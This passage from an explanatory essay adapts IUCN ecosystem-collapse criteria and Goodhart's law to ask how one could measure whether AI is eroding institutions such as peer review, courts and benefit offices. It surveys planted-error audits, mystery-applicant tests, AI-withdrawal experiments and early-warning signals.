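To make this exact, write

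$$M = G + E,$$

where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $E$ is the gap between them. Someone who rewards a high $M$ will get some mixture of high $G$ and high $E$, and the mixture depends on which of the two more often takes extreme values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three possibilities. If extreme values are more common in $G$, pushing up the measure still serves the goal. As they become more common in $E$, pushing harder stops helping, and eventually it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that a connection between $G$ and $E$ doesn't change the nature of the effect if extreme values of both are rare.

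Suppose a journal rewards reviewers for returning their reviews on time. A reviewer can meet the deadline by spending an afternoon on the paper or by pasting it into a chatbot, which may not serve the journal's goal. Even faking a review used to take some effort, but AI has made it much easier to score well on the measure without doing the work.

A measure can also go wrong without being anyone's target, as the number of articles did on the Cebuano Wikipedia.

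### Scoring the loss

The IUCN's method for ecosystems first identifies the features that define the system, then chooses what to measure. Keith and colleagues recommend indicators with a direct causal link to those features. They advise against indices that combine several indicators, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another. For example, an index that combined a court's speed and fairness could rise if the court became faster but less fair.

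The assessor then needs a reference value, a present value and a value at which the system counts as collapsed. The loss, which the IUCN calls relative severity, is

$$\text{relative severity} = \frac{\text{reference} - \text{present}}{\text{reference} - \text{collapse value}} \times 100\%.$$

Relative severity is 0 per cent for a system that hasn't changed and 100 per cent for one that has collapsed. For example, the Gonakier forests on the Senegal River depend on floods. The river's average yearly peak fell from 712 cm in 1904–1953 to 619 cm in 1954–2003. Assessors put the point of collapse at 450 to 500 cm, based on a period when trees died in large numbers. Relative severity is therefore 35 to 44 per cent.

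Here is a hypothetical case for peer review. Editors slip serious errors into test papers, and reviewers who once caught 60 per cent of them now catch 30 per cent. The assessor has set the collapse range at 10 to 20 per cent. The severity is then between

$$\frac{60-30}{60-10} = 60\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{60-30}{60-20} = 75\%.$$

Peer review that catches only 10 to 20 per cent of serious errors can fairly be said to have collapsed as a filter, because a reader can trust a reviewed paper hardly more than an unreviewed one. Suppose 30 per cent of submitted papers contain a serious error, and journals reject a paper whenever a reviewer finds one. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, about 15 per cent of the papers that pass still contain one. If they catch only 10 to 20 per cent, the figure is 26 to 28 per cent.

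The IUCN combines severity with the share of the system affected. For changes over fifty years, its thresholds are:

| Share of the system affected | Severity of 30% or more | Severity of 50% or more | Severity of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
| 50% or more | Not listed | Vulnerable | Endangered |
| 30% or more | Not listed | Not listed | Vulnerable |

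If the fall in errors caught affects 80 per cent of journals, peer review counts as Endangered. An assessor who instead measured the share of reviews returned on time would have found no loss. If that share had risen from 80 to 95 per cent, the formula would give a negative severity, which the IUCN recommends treating as zero when averaging over many sites. This also stops improvements at some journals from cancelling out losses at others.

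The formula also assumes that each point lost does equal damage. Keith and colleagues show that the same observed value can mean a severity of 20, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on how the indicator relates to collapse. In the journal example, an assessor could instead measure how much review lowers the share of flawed papers. The severity would then be 64 to 77 per cent, which still counts as Endangered. A verdict that changed under such a check would deserve much less confidence.

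### The wrong starting point

The 60 per cent in the example is invented, and the best real figure is about 30 per cent. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers, each containing nine major errors, to 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of between 2.6 and 3 of the errors in each paper, and training made little difference.

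Long before chatbots, real reviewers already performed as poorly as the hypothetical reviewers did after their decline. A critic who assumed that reviewers used to catch most errors, and then tested today's reviewers, could report a large loss that never happened.

A low starting point also makes the score unstable. If the reviewers' rate fell from 30 to 25 per cent, with the same collapse range, the severity would be anywhere from 25 to 50 per cent, which could mean that little was wrong or that peer review was Endangered. A different batch of papers could easily produce a five-point drop by chance.

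Editors could give today's reviewers the old *BMJ* test papers, which would keep the errors the same. But medical research has changed since 2008, and some chatbots' training data may include descriptions of the errors.

### How sure an assessor has to be

The IUCN lets an assessor call an ecosystem Collapsed only if the assessor is more than 99 per cent certain that it has lost its defining features everywhere it occurs. If collapse is the most likely outcome but the assessor is less certain than that, the ecosystem is listed as Critically Endangered, with Collapsed given as the worst plausible case. Under the same rule, someone who was 85 per cent sure that AI had destroyed a country's peer review would have to call it Critically Endangered.

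Showing that journals have lost their function everywhere is also hard, because a single journal that passed the test would disprove it. Suppose an assessor tests journals at random and every one fails. If 5 per cent of all journals still worked, the chance of missing them in $n$ tests would be $0.95^n$, which falls below 1 per cent only when $n$ reaches 90. If only 1 per cent still worked, it would take 459 tests to bring the chance of missing them below 1 per cent.

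To show that AI caused a collapse, researchers would need all this, as well as records from before the institution adopted AI and evidence that similar institutions without AI kept the function. Hardly anyone has measured a court's or a university's defining function in this way. When the evidence fits every category from Least Concern to Critically Endangered, the IUCN label is Data Deficient, which does not mean that the system is safe.

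The high standard applies only to the final label. Action to protect institutions that people depend on can start with less certainty. The IUCN rates an ecosystem by its worst result on any criterion, so that people can act while there is still something to save. Similarly, nobody should wait for 99 per cent certainty before asking judges to read their cases.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to find out whether a checker catches mistakes is to submit something with a known mistake. This is also cheap when the checker is an AI system. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers on psychology papers, the best system cost about 30 cents a paper. Most of the effort went into creating the errors. The first set was so obvious that the models had little trouble finding them, and the harder set is not much use as a test once published.

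Tests with human reviewers take more time. If everyone in the *BMJ* trial had spent two hours on each paper, the reviewing would have taken about 3,600 hours. Perhaps this is why such studies are rare. The literature review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found 22 randomised trials, only seven of them published since 2004.

A good test also includes clean copies, to count false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* does this and grades the errors from subtle to blatant. One system it tested, OpenReviewer, is a small AI model trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews. It found less than 3 per cent of the errors, yet a conference that relied on it would still receive reviews in the usual format.

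Planted errors may differ from the ones scientists make, and nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. The test is therefore better for tracking change over time than for estimating how many bad papers get through.

### Sending in mystery applicants

Auditors can test an office by applying to it under a false name. In October 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, applied for subsidised health insurance for four invented people. According to GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025), the federal insurance marketplace approved all four, although GAO never supplied the documents the marketplace requested. Of 20 invented applicants for 2025, 18 still had cover in September 2025, and their subsidies totalled more than $10,000 a month.

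GAO warns that so few cases can't represent everyone who enrols. The results aren't evidence about AI either, but GAO got similar results from similar tests between 2014 and 2016, and few institutions have such a record to compare against. If the marketplace now adopted AI and GAO's applicants still got through, nobody could reasonably blame the software for a weakness that existed ten years earlier.

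Larger tests can detect smaller differences but take far more work. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), research assistants sent 36,880 fictitious applications to 9,220 job openings. If employers spent one minute on each application, the study took more than 600 hours of their time.

For *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, called the Social Security helpline about 25 times. The chatbot couldn't answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. AARP calls its test unscientific, and a lawyer it interviewed said the chatbot had improved dramatically since its launch. Still, the test gave some information about the answers people get, which the agency's count of 68 million callers does not provide.

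An office could pass GAO's test by refusing everybody. Auditors would also have to check that it accepts people who qualify. That test is harder to stage, because an invented applicant has no genuine birth certificate or tax record.

### Switching the AI off

A withdrawal test compares people who have just lost access to AI with people who never had it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 667 people a series of fraction problems and let about half of them use an AI assistant, which they removed without warning for the last three problems. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent of these, while the others solved 77 per cent. The 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, but they had chosen to use it that way, so they may have been less motivated to begin with.

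An earlier version of the experiment found a much larger gap, 57 per cent against 74. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could have the assistant solve them. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second version screened everyone before the AI appeared. An institution testing its own staff could easily make the same mistake of screening them while they have AI.

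The second experiment cost about $2,300 in payments to participants. But it lasted only 15 minutes and nothing depended on the answers, so it can't show how years of use would affect a professional.

Testing professionals at work is riskier. The Polish colonoscopy clinics already had days without AI, but a hospital that switched it off as a test might miss cancers. Giving doctors old scans with known results would be safer. They should first have a few days to readjust to working without AI.

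A poor result on a withdrawal test shows that an institution depends on AI, but not that it has lost its function. Most hospitals would also do badly without electricity. The test is most useful for finding out whether an institution could recover if its AI became unavailable or proved unreliable.

### Waiting for the results

The remaining approach is to track how decisions turn out. In *Better Together* (2025), job finalists chosen with information from an AI interview passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from their CVs. A company that measured screening only by the number of CVs it read might have recorded a decline, even though its screening had improved.

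Someone who passes an interview may still do the job badly, and finding that out takes months or years. Employers also never learn how the people they rejected would have done. They could hire a few rejected applicants at random to find out, though some of them would do the job badly. A court can't convict people at random, so it would need independent reviewers to re-examine a sample of its cases, including some that nobody appealed.

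### Early-warning signals

All these tests measure a loss that has already begun. Ecologists have also looked for signs that a system is about to tip from one state into another. The best-known sign is that the system recovers more slowly from small shocks. In the lake model of Scheffer and colleagues, with the values used earlier, a clear lake turns murky when nutrient input passes about 0.66. Half of a small disturbance disappears in about 0.7 units of time when the input is 0.5, and in about 2 units when it is 0.65.

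Slower recovery should also show up in routine data. Suppose each month's deviation from normal is $\varphi$ times the last month's, plus a random shock with variance $\sigma^2$. The deviations then have a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

If $\varphi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, values in neighbouring months become more alike and the variance nearly quadruples. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea by gradually adding predatory fish to a lake. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

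Early warning signals have performed much less well in ordinary monitoring data. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe and colleagues (2016) examined 126 records of marine and freshwater plants and animals. When they used rising variance as the signal, only about one alarm in seven was associated with an abrupt change, and about four in five abrupt changes had no alarm.

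Warning signs found in past collapses can be misleading. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they looked only at the runs that collapsed, they often found apparent warning signs. A researcher who studies only famous institutional failures could likewise mistake chance patterns for warning signs.

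These warning signals may also be unreliable in social data. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal and colleagues, 2016) found that stock prices became more variable before major crashes but did not recover more slowly from shocks. Stock prices are available daily, while many courts publish figures once a year and sometimes change what they count. A function that fades steadily may also never reach a tipping point, which is what the signals are meant to detect.

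AI can even reverse a warning signal such as slow recovery from shocks. If a strike leaves a court with a backlog, software that drafts rulings might help clear it in two months instead of six. The court would seem to recover faster, whether or not any judge had read the cases. Warning signals would be more informative if they came from a long series of direct tests, such as planting errors every month for ten years and counting how many the reviewers catch. But anyone with that series could simply check whether reviewers were catching fewer errors.
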